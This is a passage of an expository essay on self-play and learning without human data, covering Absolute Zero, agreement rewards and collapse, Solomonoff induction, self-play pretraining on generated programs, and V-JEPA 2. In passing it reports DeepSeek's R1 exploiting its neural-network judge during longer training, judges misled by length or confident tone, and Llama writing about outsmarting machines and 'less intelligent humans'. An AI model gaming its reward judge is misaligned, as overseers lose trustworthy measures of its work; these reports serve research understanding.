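Zhao and colleagues emphasise that their 7B Coder model beat the best comparable system trained on human-written problems, which scored 48.6. But that system started from the plain Qwen2.5-7B model, and Absolute Zero reached only 46.8 from the same starting point. Training on human-written problems also gave slightly better results with Llama, at 20.5 against 19.2. Absolute Zero was clearly ahead of the alternatives when they all started from the Coder model. The results show that self-made tasks can be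 about as useful as human-written ones for models of this size, which is still remarkable, but not that they are better in general.

Learning to choose tasks contributed little to the model's improvement. When the researchers trained the plain 7B model only to solve tasks, not to propose them, it scored 45.4, compared with 46.8 when it was trained to do both. Most of the benefit apparently came from practising on a supply of checked tasks.

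The "zero data" in the paper's subtitle means no further human data. The models could propose sensible tasks because they had already learned Python from programs that people wrote. People also designed Python, the three kinds of task, the instructions to the model and the rewards. Pretraining also influences what models propose when they have no examples to work from. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, asked several models to write queries without examples, and each produced a markedly different collection. The most varied collection scored 12.0 on a scale that estimates how many distinct kinds of query a collection contains. Giving a proposer an existing set of instructions to draw on raised the score to 29.1.

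Pretraining may also explain why Llama wrote, during one task, that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Nothing in the reward concerned people or rival machines, so the wording probably came from its pretraining text.

### New ability or better use of old ability?

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training teaches a model anything new or makes it better at using what it learned in pretraining. One way to investigate is to give the model many attempts at each problem. The measure pass@K is the share of problems for which at least one of K attempts is right. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

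chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^K

If a model has a probability p = 0.1 of solving a problem on each attempt, a single attempt usually fails, but at least one of 32 attempts succeeds about 97% of the time. If training raises p to 0.8, the success rate for a single attempt rises from 10% to 80%, while the success rate over 32 attempts rises only from about 97% to nearly 100%. A model with no chance of solving the problem would fail however many attempts it made.

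*DeepSeekMath* reported an early result of this kind. Reinforcement learning raised a 7B model's score on a set of competition problems from 46.8% to 51.7%. It also raised accuracy when the model's most common answer over several attempts counted as its final one, but it did not raise pass@K, the share of problems for which at least one of K attempts is correct. The paper concludes that training apparently made the model give correct answers it could already produce more often, rather than improving its fundamental capabilities.

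This test was limited because the model had already trained on the same questions, and its answers could be no longer than 1,024 tokens, compared with 65,536 in the later part of R1-Zero's training. *DeepSeekMath* suggests that the narrow choice of questions and the simple way of generating answers could explain the result. Pass@K can also make the original model look better than it is, because when answers are single numbers, a model with many attempts will sometimes reach the right one without sound reasoning.

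The results of Absolute Zero also suggest that pretraining matters. Larger Coder models gained more than smaller ones, and the 7B model with extra training in code gained more than the plain 7B model. Guo and colleagues, whose model trained for much longer, likewise conclude that pretrained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning, and that hard questions and a reliable verifier can bring it out.

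Benchmark scores can also rise for reasons other than better ability in mathematics or code. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) cites work from the same year by Yan and colleagues, who found that corrupted rewards can lead language models to use shortcuts based on memorised material. If a model's test scores improve even though its rewards were wrong, the model cannot have learned the subject from those rewards.

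Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to every possible text, so in a sense it can already produce any solution. AlphaZero's untrained network also gave some probability to every strong move, yet nobody would say it could already play chess. Training can put a solution within practical reach by making the model more reliable at steps it could already do. Suppose a solution needs 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the solution about once in a million attempts. If training raises its reliability at each step to 95%, it will succeed about 36% of the time.

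The same arithmetic explains why these systems must get some answers right early in training. If a model succeeds once in a million attempts, all 16 answers in a group will almost always be wrong, and GRPO will have nothing to reinforce. A network with random weights would have this problem on nearly every mathematics question. AlphaZero didn't have it because one of two random players can still win. A language model needs either pretraining or a series of problems that starts very easy and gradually gets harder.

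So pretraining is a large part of why current methods work, and the evidence from DeepSeek and Absolute Zero fits the idea that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens abilities the pretrained model already has. It is still unclear how far reinforcement learning can build on those abilities with much longer training and harder problems.

### When a model trusts its own agreement

Absolute Zero relies on an interpreter to check answers. Where no such check exists, one alternative is to reward a model for giving the answer it produces most often. If 12 of 16 attempts give the same answer, that answer is often right. Yu and colleagues describe experiments in which two mathematics models were repeatedly trained on their own answers. Over three rounds, the smaller model's score rose from 37.1 to 40.3 and the larger model's from 45.3 to 50.6, but further rounds brought little improvement or made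 the models worse.

Rewarding agreement can reinforce wrong answers, because training favours the most common answer whether or not it is correct. Suppose a program prints 7, and a model predicts 7 in six of 16 attempts and 8 in the other ten. If the reward is the share of attempts that agree, each correct answer gets 6/16 = 0.375 and each wrong one gets 10/16 = 0.625. GRPO then gives the correct answers an advantage of −1.29 and the wrong ones 0.77. The model will predict 8 more often next time, which will raise the reward for 8 further. Once all 16 attempts predict 8, the reward is at its maximum, the advantages are zero, and training can no longer correct the mistake.

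Pu and colleagues studied this danger in self-play like that of Absolute Zero, which other researchers had extended to searching for information and reading long documents. They started from a Qwen model with four billion weights, which proposed Python programs and predicted their output. In some runs, a filter admitted a program to the training set only if it ran without errors and gave the same output twice. In others, almost any proposed program could enter.

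They also varied the rewards. The solver's reward depended either on the true output or on agreement among 16 answers. The proposer's reward was higher when the solver failed, with failure judged against either the true output or the output the proposer had claimed. The researchers repeated the experiment in a toy language of 15 simple operations. The model could not have learned this language in pretraining, and every valid program in it has exactly one output.

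| Filter | Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, toy language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | about 0.14 | about 0.53 |
| On | True output | True output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | True output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Claimed output | True output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
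| Off | True output | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

With the filter, the model learned under all three combinations of rewards, even when the solver was rewarded only for agreement. Without it, accuracy in Python fell below 0.01 under every combination tested. In the unfiltered runs with agreement rewards, the solver reached almost perfect agreement and almost zero accuracy within about 200 steps.

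Rewarding agreement worked even though the model started with an accuracy of only 0.14. One likely reason is that correct answers resemble each other while mistakes vary. If four of 16 attempts are right and the other 12 are all different, each right answer receives a reward of 0.25 and each wrong one about 0.06. Pu and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by He and colleagues, which found that rewards of this kind succeed only when a model's confidence already matches correctness. Unfiltered programs break that link because when a task has no definite answer, the model's attempts can easily agree without being right.

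Checking the solver against the true output did not help in Python because many of the unfiltered programs had no stable output. Some depended on the order in which Python listed the members of a set, so an answer could be right on one run and wrong on the next. The toy language has no such programs, and there rewards based on the true output kept solvers close to their starting accuracy, preventing a collapse but bringing no clear improvement. The paper's general claim that no reward is sufficient without the filter therefore needs a qualification.

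The model improved by 0.07 to 0.10 in the toy language, compared with more than 0.5 in Python. We would expect this if training mainly brings out what a model learned in pretraining rather than adding new ability. But the starting levels were so different that the comparison is only suggestive, and some of the gain in Python could have come from learning the expected answer format.

Letting faulty programs through the filter can harm a model without lowering its average test score. When Pu and colleagues admitted 5% of the faulty programs, the gap between the solver's agreement and its accuracy on training tasks grew from 0.16 to 0.44, while its test accuracy hardly changed. When they admitted 40%, accuracy at predicting outputs collapsed to 0.004, but the average over a mixed set of tests was still slightly above its starting level. In another run, they began admitting 5% after 150 clean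 steps, and accuracy at step 450 was 0.420, compared with 0.674 when no faulty programs were admitted. This is hard to reconcile with the mild effect of admitting 5% from the beginning, so the exact thresholds are uncertain.

Even with a perfect filter, the model improved quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly as it practised on old tasks, and then levelled off. By the end, fewer than 1% of its proposals qualified for training. In chess self-play, the opponent improves whenever the program does, but this proposer ran out of new tasks at the right level. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding tasks from outside, which would bring back some of the human input that self-play was meant to replace.

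### Model collapse

The failure of unfiltered self-play resembles model collapse, in which a model gets worse because it trains on the output of earlier models. This happens mainly because rare material gets lost. Suppose that 1% of human chess games use a certain opening, and a model learns this frequency exactly. If it then generates 100 games to train the next model, there is a 37% chance that none will include the opening, and the next model will not learn it. These losses accumulate over many generations, and later models cannot recover what has disappeared.

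Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, analyse groups of models that learn from each other's output. They say a model has collapsed if its error is much larger than it would have been after training on the same amount of natural data. For linear regression and a broad class of other statistical methods, they prove that errors stay under control over any number of training rounds if every model receives information from a reliable source, either directly or through other models. A model that learns only from itself collapses.

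Learning from one's own output is thus not always harmful. *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical game. A learner sees valid sentences from an unknown language mixed with its own earlier sentences, some of which may be invalid. It must eventually produce only new, valid sentences. If it must succeed after a fixed number of different examples, whatever the language, the mixture makes the task no harder. But if that number may depend on the language, then for some sets of languages the task is possible with clean examples and impossible with the mixture. Racca and colleagues also note that researchers still debate how serious and how inevitable model collapse is in practice.

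These theories do not cover reinforcement learning, so they do not directly explain what happened in the self-play experiments. Ordinary model collapse can result from chance omissions, whereas an agreement reward pushes a model towards the answers it already gives most often. But both failures occur when a system learns from its own output without enough outside correction. In Absolute Zero, the interpreter provides that correction every time it runs a program.

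### Formal proofs and tasks that no program can check

Formal mathematics has an even stricter verifier than Python. A proof checker checks whether each step of a proof written in a formal language follows from the axioms and rules, so a wrong proof earns no reward, however convincing it looks. The axioms serve the same purpose as the rules of chess do for AlphaZero. AlphaProof, the olympiad system that Silver and Sutton discuss, started with human proofs but learned mainly from this kind of feedback.

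Another system, Minimo, also invents the statements it tries to prove. Zhao and colleagues describe it as self-play for formal mathematics, in which one agent makes conjectures, another tries to prove them, and reinforcement learning trains both together. Absolute Zero has the same two roles, and Minimo can fail in similar ways. A proof checker establishes whether a theorem is true but not whether it is worth proving, so the conjecturing agent can fill its training with valid but uninteresting statements. According to Pu and colleagues, a 2026 system called Self-Guided Self-Play tries to prevent this by adding a guide that scores proposed problems for relevance.

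Most tasks outside mathematics and code have no reliable verifier. To train DeepSeek's R1 to be helpful, Guo and colleagues had to use a neural network as the judge. They restricted this reward to the last 400 steps of a 1,700-step stage, because longer training led the model to exploit the judge. Yu and colleagues found that most research on self-play for language models has focused on tasks that a program can check. They also tested nine models as judges on answers whose length, formatting or confident tone could mislead a judge. The models' average accuracy ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 without a list of criteria and from 0.64 to 0.84 with one, but choosing the criteria involves deciding what makes an answer good.

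## Can a system learn anything general from computation alone?

DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the Absolute Zero models improved greatly without human solutions to copy, but only after training on a vast amount of human text. A more radical approach is to skip the human text too and train a network from scratch on the output of computer programs that no person wrote, then test it on real writing, pictures and sound. This can work only if very different kinds of data have something in common, and a well-known theorem seems to rule that out.

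### The no-free-lunch theorem

No-free-lunch theorems state that no learner does better than any other on average over every possible world. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate this with a person who eats oatmeal every morning and tries to predict, from previous mornings, whether it will be tasty (T) or not (N). Over three mornings there are eight possible worlds. Suppose one learner expects each day to be like the day before, another expects the opposite of the day before, and both guess T on the first day. They make these numbers of mistakes:

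| World | Expects the same | Expects the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 12 | 12 |

Both learners get 12 of 24 predictions wrong, as random guessing would on average. The same is true of all 128 possible learners. Each one makes no mistakes in one world, one mistake in three worlds, two in another three, and three in the last. This happens because, whatever the person has observed so far, half of the worlds that fit the observations continue with T and half with N.

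David Wolpert, who proved early versions of the theorem, concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject this reading, arguing that giving every world the same weight amounts to assuming from the start that learning is impossible. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) make the same point in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*. Under this assumption, the sky would be just as likely to be green as blue tomorrow, even after a thousand years of blue skies.

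Sterkenburg and Grünwald do accept the weaker conclusion that any learner that works only from data must have an inductive bias. A network trained on computation alone therefore needs a bias that suits the real world. This raises the question of how much people must know about the world to provide that bias.

### Solomonoff induction

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed a bias towards simple explanations of any kind. Imagine a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run every possible program, and choose each bit of its program by tossing a coin. The probability that the machine's output begins with a sequence x is

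M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p)

where the sum is over the programs p that make the machine print x. A particular 10-bit program has a chance of 1 in 1,024, and a 20-bit program has a chance of about one in a million, so short programs count for much more.

To predict what follows x, Solomonoff induction compares the weights of the programs that have printed x. Suppose only two programs fit the data. One has 10 bits and will print 0 next, and the other has 15 bits and will print 1. The shorter program has 2⁵ = 32 times the weight, so the probability of 0 is 32/33, or about 97%. If 1 appears instead, the shorter program no longer fits the data and is discarded.

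This method's total expected error is limited. If it gives the true source of the data a weight w, its expected squared error, summed over the whole sequence, is at most ln 2 × log₂(1/w), a bound that Suwandi (2026) uses in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*. A source with a 100-bit program has a weight of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the total is at most about 69, however long the sequence becomes.

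Solomonoff induction is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem because it gives some worlds more weight than others, whereas the theorem averages over all of them equally. Nearly all possible sequences look like coin tosses. Fewer than one in 1,000 sequences of a given length have a program more than 10 bits shorter than themselves, so the theorem's average consists almost entirely of worlds with nothing to learn. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that Solomonoff's method needs only the assumption that the world has structure of some kind. Lattimore and Hutter prove that this assumption lets some learner do better than chance at sorting items into two classes, but they call the result "extremely weak" because the advantage may be tiny.

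The first of two main difficulties is that no computer can calculate M(x). That would require identifying which programs eventually print x, and no general procedure can determine whether a running program will ever print anything more. A real system can only approximate M(x), for instance by stopping each program after a fixed number of steps.

The choice of machine is also arbitrary. The length of a program depends on the language, and someone could design a language in which a single instruction prints *Hamlet*. The usual reply is that any universal machine can simulate any other using a translation program. If the translator is 500 bits long, switching machines lengthens the shortest program for any sequence by at most 500 bits. The bound on total error then rises by at most about 347, which hardly matters over a billion predictions.

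The choice of machine can matter a great deal over a hundred predictions, however. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that its effect can be fairly large on short sequences, and say that it fades with longer ones for "natural" machines. But deciding which machines are natural takes some judgement. Even an ideal universal learner would therefore start with a bias that its designers chose, though a very weak one.

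In practice, researchers train a neural network on the output of many programs and hope that it comes to predict roughly as Solomonoff induction would. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) gives some reason for optimism, arguing that real-world problems share a good deal of structure and that the biases of neural networks already suit it. But a network that is accurate on average can still do badly on complicated sources, because these are rare in its training. Suwandi describes a result by Li and Teng (2026), who bound a network's total error by a constant multiple of

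K + η · 2^K

Here K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the source, and η measures how far the network's average training loss is above the ideal. If η is 0.01, the second term is about 10 for a 10-bit source and more than 10,000 for a 20-bit one. Li and Teng also show that infinitely many sources produce errors of this order. This is a worst case, and the errors on natural data may be much smaller, but it suggests that the choice of training programs is important.

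### Training on programs that a network writes

Programs that receive only random numbers contain no information about the outside world. Bloem (2025) argues in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* that a network can still learn something useful from their output, because learning depends on structure as well as information. A string of random letters contains a lot of information but nothing predictable. If a program repeats, reverses or combines those letters, it adds no information, but its output has patterns that a network can learn. Some of these patterns may also occur in natural data.

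Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, built a system that searches for programs with useful patterns. It consists of two networks that both start with random weights. A generator writes short programs, and a learner trains to predict their output. Each round has three steps:

1. The generator proposes programs, and the system adds some programs from earlier rounds, including altered copies of successful ones.
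2. A universal machine runs each program, which prints a sequence of bytes (numbers from 0 to 255). A program can also read random bytes as input.
3. The learner adjusts its weights to predict each byte from those before it, and the generator receives a reward for each program according to how useful its output was to the learner.

The programs are written in a variant of Brainfuck, a minimal language with eight instructions for moving along a row of memory cells, changing their values, repeating steps, reading and printing. With unlimited memory and time, the language could express any computation. The machine ignores unmatched brackets, so every string of instructions is a valid program.

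One program that the generator found is S,[[.C>.C>]. It prints the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. S only marks the beginning. The comma reads a random byte into the current cell, and the machine ignores the extra bracket. The instructions inside the remaining brackets repeat for as long as the current cell is not zero when the machine reaches a bracket. The full stop prints the current cell, C adds its value to each of the next two cells and then clears it, and > moves one cell to the right. If the random byte is 1, the memory changes as follows:

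| Step | Prints | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 | Cell 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a byte | – | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| .C> | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| .C> | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| .C> | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| .C> | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 3 |

The next numbers are 5, 8, and so on. Values start again from 0 after 255, so 144 and 233 are followed by 121 instead of 377.

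Programs of this kind appeared by round 512, though nobody had shown the generator a Fibonacci sequence or rewarded it for producing one. Cowsik and colleagues also drew 164 million programs at random, equivalent to about 160,000 rounds, and none printed a Fibonacci sequence. The generator's program isn't the shortest possible, since `,[.C>]` does the same thing.

People did contribute to this discovery, however. Cowsik and colleagues added ten shortcuts to the language, including C, to stand for patterns that human programmers often use in Brainfuck. C adds a number to the next two cells, which makes a Fibonacci program much easier to write. The random programs could use the same shortcuts, so the shortcuts don't explain why the generator did better.

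### Rewarding what the learner can build on

Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding the generator for programs whose output was hard to predict. Random bytes are the hardest to predict, though, and the learner gains nothing from them. They instead chose a reward that compares what a program could teach the learner with what the learner has recently managed to learn. In round e, a program whose output is y receives

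r = | Σ gⱼ · Pⱼ · (θⱼ(e/2) − θⱼ(e)) |

The sum is over the learner's weights. θⱼ(e) is the current value of weight j, and θⱼ(e/2) is its value halfway through training so far. The gradient gⱼ is the rate at which the learner's loss on y changes as weight j increases. Pⱼ adjusts for the size of the training procedure's steps for that weight.

Suppose the learner has only two weights and every P is 1. In round 1,000, the first weight is 0.3 higher than it was in round 500, and the second has not changed, so the differences are −0.3 and 0. Now consider three programs:

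- For one program, the loss would fall if the first weight rose further, and the gradient is (−2, 0). Its reward is |−2 × −0.3| = 0.6.
- Another depends only on the second weight, and its gradient is (0, −2). Its reward is 0.
- The learner already predicts the last one perfectly. Its gradient is (0, 0), so its reward is also 0.

Random bytes should receive little reward, because the changes that would help the learner fit one random sequence are unlikely to match the direction in which it has been improving. The generator then trains on these rewards with a version of GRPO, and a penalty keeps it from moving too far from choosing instructions at random.

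The vertical bars in the formula remove the sign of the result, so a program with a gradient of (2, 0) would also earn 0.6, although learning from it would undo the learner's recent progress. When Cowsik and colleagues rewarded only programs that continued the progress, results were slightly better on text and C code and slightly worse on the other natural data. They had chosen the reward by trying several candidates at a small scale, so it also reflects human judgement about what worked.

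### Results on text, images, sound and DNA

Cowsik and colleagues tested the learner on natural data without training it further. At each position, the learner received the preceding bytes and assigned a probability to every possible next byte. They measured its loss in bits per byte, which is the average of −log₂ of the probability it assigned to the correct next byte. Guessing uniformly among all 256 values gives a loss of 8 bits per byte.

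The table shows results for learners with one million weights. "Shuffled rewards" means the programs in each round received each other's rewards, and "random programs" means there was no generator.

| Data | Self-play | Shuffled rewards | Random programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 5.34 | 5.96 | 7.75 |
| C code | 4.16 | 4.79 | 7.92 |
| Images | 5.96 | 7.14 | 7.83 |
| Audio (8-bit) | 2.27 | 2.91 | 3.93 |
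| Melodies | 2.20 | 3.26 | 7.09 |
| DNA | 2.29 | 2.50 | 3.02 |
| Random bytes | 8.02 | 8.02 | 8.02 |

Self-play was clearly better than random programs on every kind of natural data, and, as expected, no method helped with random bytes. But with shuffled rewards, the learner still achieved about three quarters of the improvement on text and just over a third on images, so other parts of the procedure, perhaps the reuse and alteration of earlier programs, must contribute a good deal.

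Performance was low in absolute terms. DNA has four bases, and this data set wrote them in both capital and small letters, making eight symbols. Treating all eight as equally likely would take 3 bits per symbol, about what the learner achieved with random programs. Also using the fact that capitals and small letters come in long stretches would reduce this to slightly more than 2. The self-play learner's score of 2.29 therefore doesn't suggest that it had found much structure specific to genetics.

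The main result of the study is that performance improved predictably with more computing. For each kind of data, Cowsik and colleagues took the best result at every level of computing C and fitted the curve

L(C) = E + A · C^(−α)

L is the loss, E is the level it approaches as computing increases, A is a constant, and α determines how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks. For text, α was 0.123, so ten times as much computing reduces the part of the loss above E by about 25%. Halving that part would take about 280 times as much computing. The exponents for images, 16-bit audio and C code ranged from 0.066 to 0.145, while DNA was an outlier at 0.435.

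These exponents are broadly similar to those other researchers have found when training directly on natural data (0.048 to 0.099 for text, for instance). The results can still differ in quality, because even a curve with a higher exponent can level off at a much higher loss.

Cowsik and colleagues compared self-play with two alternatives. The first, training on random programs, improved performance much more slowly, although the programs came from the same language and could in principle include every useful one. The second was training on sequences from random grammars. Such a grammar starts with a symbol and repeatedly replaces it according to rules, as a sentence can break down into a noun phrase and a verb phrase. Training on these sequences worked better than self-play for text and code, but much worse for images, music and audio.

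The grammars in this comparison contained no human text either, since the researchers drew their symbols and rules at random. But people chose to use grammars, which have a nested structure much like that of language and code. On text, a little human knowledge of what structure to expect therefore helped more than the generator's search. Self-play did better where the designers' assumptions did not fit the data.

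The learner could also work out some simple tasks from examples in its input, without any change to its weights. It became almost perfectly accurate at reversing a string, looking up pairs of values and following a stack (a list where the last item added is the first removed). After about four examples of adding two numbers, it got the lower half of the answer's binary digits right, and after about eight it got the upper half right too. Training on random programs produced little of this ability, and training on grammars produced it mainly for looking up pairs.

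All the models had fewer than 25 million weights, a tiny fraction of the number in a modern chat model, and it isn't known whether the trend continues in larger ones. Human data also had some influence, because Cowsik and colleagues used results on web text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate, although they never trained the weights on either. This makes the results for text and DNA less independent than those for images and sound, and it may be related to DNA's unusual exponent.

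### Random networks instead of programs

Bloem had found something similar a year earlier with a simpler method. He passed random characters through a randomly weighted LSTM, an older type of network for sequences. He then passed some of the output through further random LSTMs, each of which added more structure. He trained a separate network on about 20 million of the resulting sequences, without a generator to select the useful ones.

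Bloem compared this network with a Markov model, which looks for earlier places in the same passage where the last few characters occurred and predicts whatever followed them. Without any training on natural data, the network did better than the Markov model on Wikipedia, a German book and computer code, and larger networks did better still. But the Markov model did better on most of the artificial tests. The network also failed to learn a task in which each random string of six bits appears again in reverse, which Bloem says should be easy for a truly universal model.

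Bloem's largest network, judging by its dimensions, had roughly 400 million weights, far more than any Cowsik and colleagues tested. His results therefore give some reason to think that training on computation can keep helping at larger sizes. They also show that a fixed source can be useful, even though random Brainfuck programs were a poor one. In his comparison, random LSTMs worked better than random programs, possibly because the LSTMs ran faster on his hardware or produced patterns more like natural text. This is a practical case of the objection about the choice of machine, since two sources of "random computation" can give quite different biases.

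Both studies also found that networks given this training needed less data later. Bloem's network needed about a million fewer training sequences than an untrained one to reach a similar result on natural data. When Cowsik and colleagues' model started from self-play, it needed 421 million bytes of image data instead of 588 million, and 320 million bytes of audio instead of 496 million. The difference in loss had narrowed considerably by the end of training. Neither comparison counted the computation used for the earlier training, and leaving it out makes sense only if many later models share that training.

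### Universal structure and contingent information

Cowsik and colleagues explain these results by dividing what a model learns from natural data into two parts. Universal structure consists of regularities that many sources share, such as repetition, recursion and the building of larger patterns from smaller ones. The rest is contingent information, such as the spelling of English words. They suggest that a model's loss depends on both:

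L = E + A/N^α + B/D꜀^β + C/Dᵤ^γ

N is the number of weights, D꜀ is the amount of contingent information available in training, and Dᵤ is the amount of universal structure. The other letters are constants. More self-play increases only Dᵤ, so the loss falls at first but then levels off at a value that depends on the missing contingent information.

More computing cannot supply that information. Two worlds could be identical except that people in one call a dog "dog" and people in the other call it "blick". If a generator and a learner observe neither world, the same code and the same random numbers will produce the same weights in both, so the weights can't favour the right word in each. The generator might print a true English sentence by luck, but nothing in its training would distinguish that sentence from a false one. The same argument applies to any other contingent fact. Whether it applies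 to moral claims depends on whether any of them are true in every possible world.

The learner does get some contingent information during the tests, because it sees the text before each prediction. It can notice that spaces are common and that certain letters tend to follow others, and use this to predict what comes next. Cowsik and colleagues point out that a model given unlimited preceding data might be able to learn any subject this way. Training on computation could therefore teach a system how to learn from observations, but the system would still need the observations.

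The argument about the two worlds is sound, but the evidence for the equation is weaker. The exponents are similar with and without natural data, so Cowsik and colleagues tentatively suggest that universal structure may account for much of what ordinary models gain from more data. But different processes can produce similar curves, and the researchers did not measure D꜀ or Dᵤ separately. It can also be hard to tell which part a regularity belongs to. For example, neighbouring points in a photograph usually have similar colours. Many simple programs could imitate this pattern, but it is also a fact about light and surfaces in our world.

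### What animals inherit

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) that most animal behaviour comes from the genome, not from learning. Spiders can hunt as soon as they are born, and a colt can walk within hours. Closely related species of deer mice dig different types of burrow, and young mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. In his view, the fact that young animals learn quickly without labelled examples doesn't show that a good general learning method needs very little to start with.

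The human genome is too small to list every connection in the brain. Zador estimates that a human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 connections each, and that specifying where each connection goes would take about 37 bits, or 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits in total. The genome has about 3 × 10⁹ letters of two bits each, so the full list would be about 600,000 times too large to fit (Zador says at least a million). Genes must therefore encode general rules for wiring a brain. Zador calls this limit the "genomic bottleneck" and suggests that it favours rules that work in many situations.

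In his account, evolution is a slow outer process that gives animals their inductive bias, and learning is a fast inner process that depends on it. For example, young rats form a mental map the first time they explore an open space. Their tendency to make maps is innate, but they have to learn what each place is like. Training on computation resembles the outer process because it prepares a network to learn faster from new data.

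Zador goes further and claims that only a machine structured like a brain could match human abilities. He wrote in 2019 that neural networks could not approach a four-year-old's use of language. Language models without a particularly brain-like design have since become fluent by training on enormous amounts of text, which counts against his claim. But their fluency doesn't undermine his explanation of why animals need so much less experience than these models.

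Evolution also shows that a useful inductive bias can develop without a teacher. But evolution did not work by computation alone, because animals with unsuitable brains left fewer descendants in the real world. Rats, for example, are born with an aversion to the smell of fox urine. Their ancestors' survival depended on this information about their particular environment, which self-play with random programs could not have provided.

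## What can be learned from video and images without labels?

Recordings of the real world contain facts particular to our world, which random programs lack. A video of a kitchen shows that cups fall when someone lets go of them and that milk is white, and a network can learn from the video without labels. Some self-supervised methods predict the pixels in a hidden part of the recording, while others predict a summary of that part.

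### Pixels or summaries

A network that predicts pixels outputs a colour value for every hidden point, and training reduces the difference between these values and the real ones. The real values come from the recording, so the network can't make the task easier by changing them. But many details are unpredictable. Suppose a pixel in a windblown tree is equally likely to be dark (0) or bright (1). If the loss is the squared error, the best prediction is 0.5, which looks like a grey blur, and more training can't bring the average error below 0.25. Leaves, grass and water produce many such pixels, and predicting them uses capacity that could have gone into learning how objects move.

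The alternative uses two networks. An encoder summarizes each patch of the recording as a list of numbers, and a predictor estimates the summaries of the hidden patches. The encoder can leave out the position of each leaf and keep the fact that there is a tree.

However, the encoder now influences the right answers as well as the predictions. If it gives every patch of every video the summary (0, 0), the predictor can always predict (0, 0). The loss is then zero even though the network has learned nothing. Researchers call this representation collapse. It is different from model collapse, which can occur when models train on their own output.

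### How V-JEPA 2 learns

Meta's V-JEPA 2 predicts summaries. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained it on more than a million hours of internet video and a million still images. Its largest encoder has about a billion weights.

For most of training, a clip has 16 frames of 256 by 256 pixels. The system divides it into patches of 16 by 16 pixels that each span two frames, which makes 2,048 patches. It then removes large blocks of the picture for the whole length of the clip, so the network can't simply copy the missing part from a neighbouring frame. Training minimises

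loss = ‖P(Δ, E(x)) − sg(Ē(y))‖₁

Here x is the clip with patches missing, y is the complete clip, E is the encoder, P is the predictor, and Δ gives the positions of the missing patches. The double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. If the predictor gives (0.2, 0.9) for a missing patch whose summary is (0.5, 0.7), the loss is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5.

The safeguard against collapse is in the last term. The target summaries come from Ē, a copy of the encoder whose weights θ̄ slowly follow the encoder's weights θ:

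new θ̄ = α · θ̄ + (1 − α) · θ

If α is 0.999, the copy moves a thousandth of the way towards the encoder at each step. The "sg" stands for stop-gradient: training adjusts only the prediction, not the target, to make the two match. This removes the direct pressure to make all summaries alike. Collapse is still possible, because identical summaries would give a loss of zero, but in practice the safeguard has worked well enough to train very large models.

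The targets keep changing, so a falling loss doesn't prove that the summaries are getting better. *OmniRAS* (2026), a study of video models for robot-assisted surgery, makes this point about V-JEPA 2.1, a successor that adds a training signal for individual patches and at several depths of the encoder. Researchers therefore judge progress with probes, like those used to look for chess concepts in AlphaZero, and train these probes on labelled examples. The labels never change the encoder's weights, but they influence which version researchers keep.

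### From watching to moving a robot arm

V-JEPA 2 could not plan after this training because its predictions did not depend on an agent's possible actions. So Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. The new predictor takes the encoder's summary of a frame, along with the arm's position and next movement, and predicts the summary of the next frame.

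To use this model, a person supplies a picture of the desired result. The planner looks for the movement a that minimises

‖P(a; s, z) − z(goal)‖₁

where s is the arm's position, z is the summary of the current view and z(goal) is the summary of the picture. It tries 800 random movements, keeps those with the best predicted results, tries new ones close to them, and repeats this ten times. The arm makes the chosen movement and the planner starts again.

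Assran and colleagues tested the system in two labs that had contributed none of the training data, with 20 attempts at each task. They compared it with Octo, a model trained to imitate the actions in recorded robot demonstrations.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 with robot data | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and place it elsewhere | 80% | 15% |
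| Pick up a box and place it elsewhere | 65% | 10% |

This result shows that a model trained mostly on video can guide simple actions after training on a small amount of robot data. The two systems differ in too many other ways for this to be a fair comparison of prediction and imitation.

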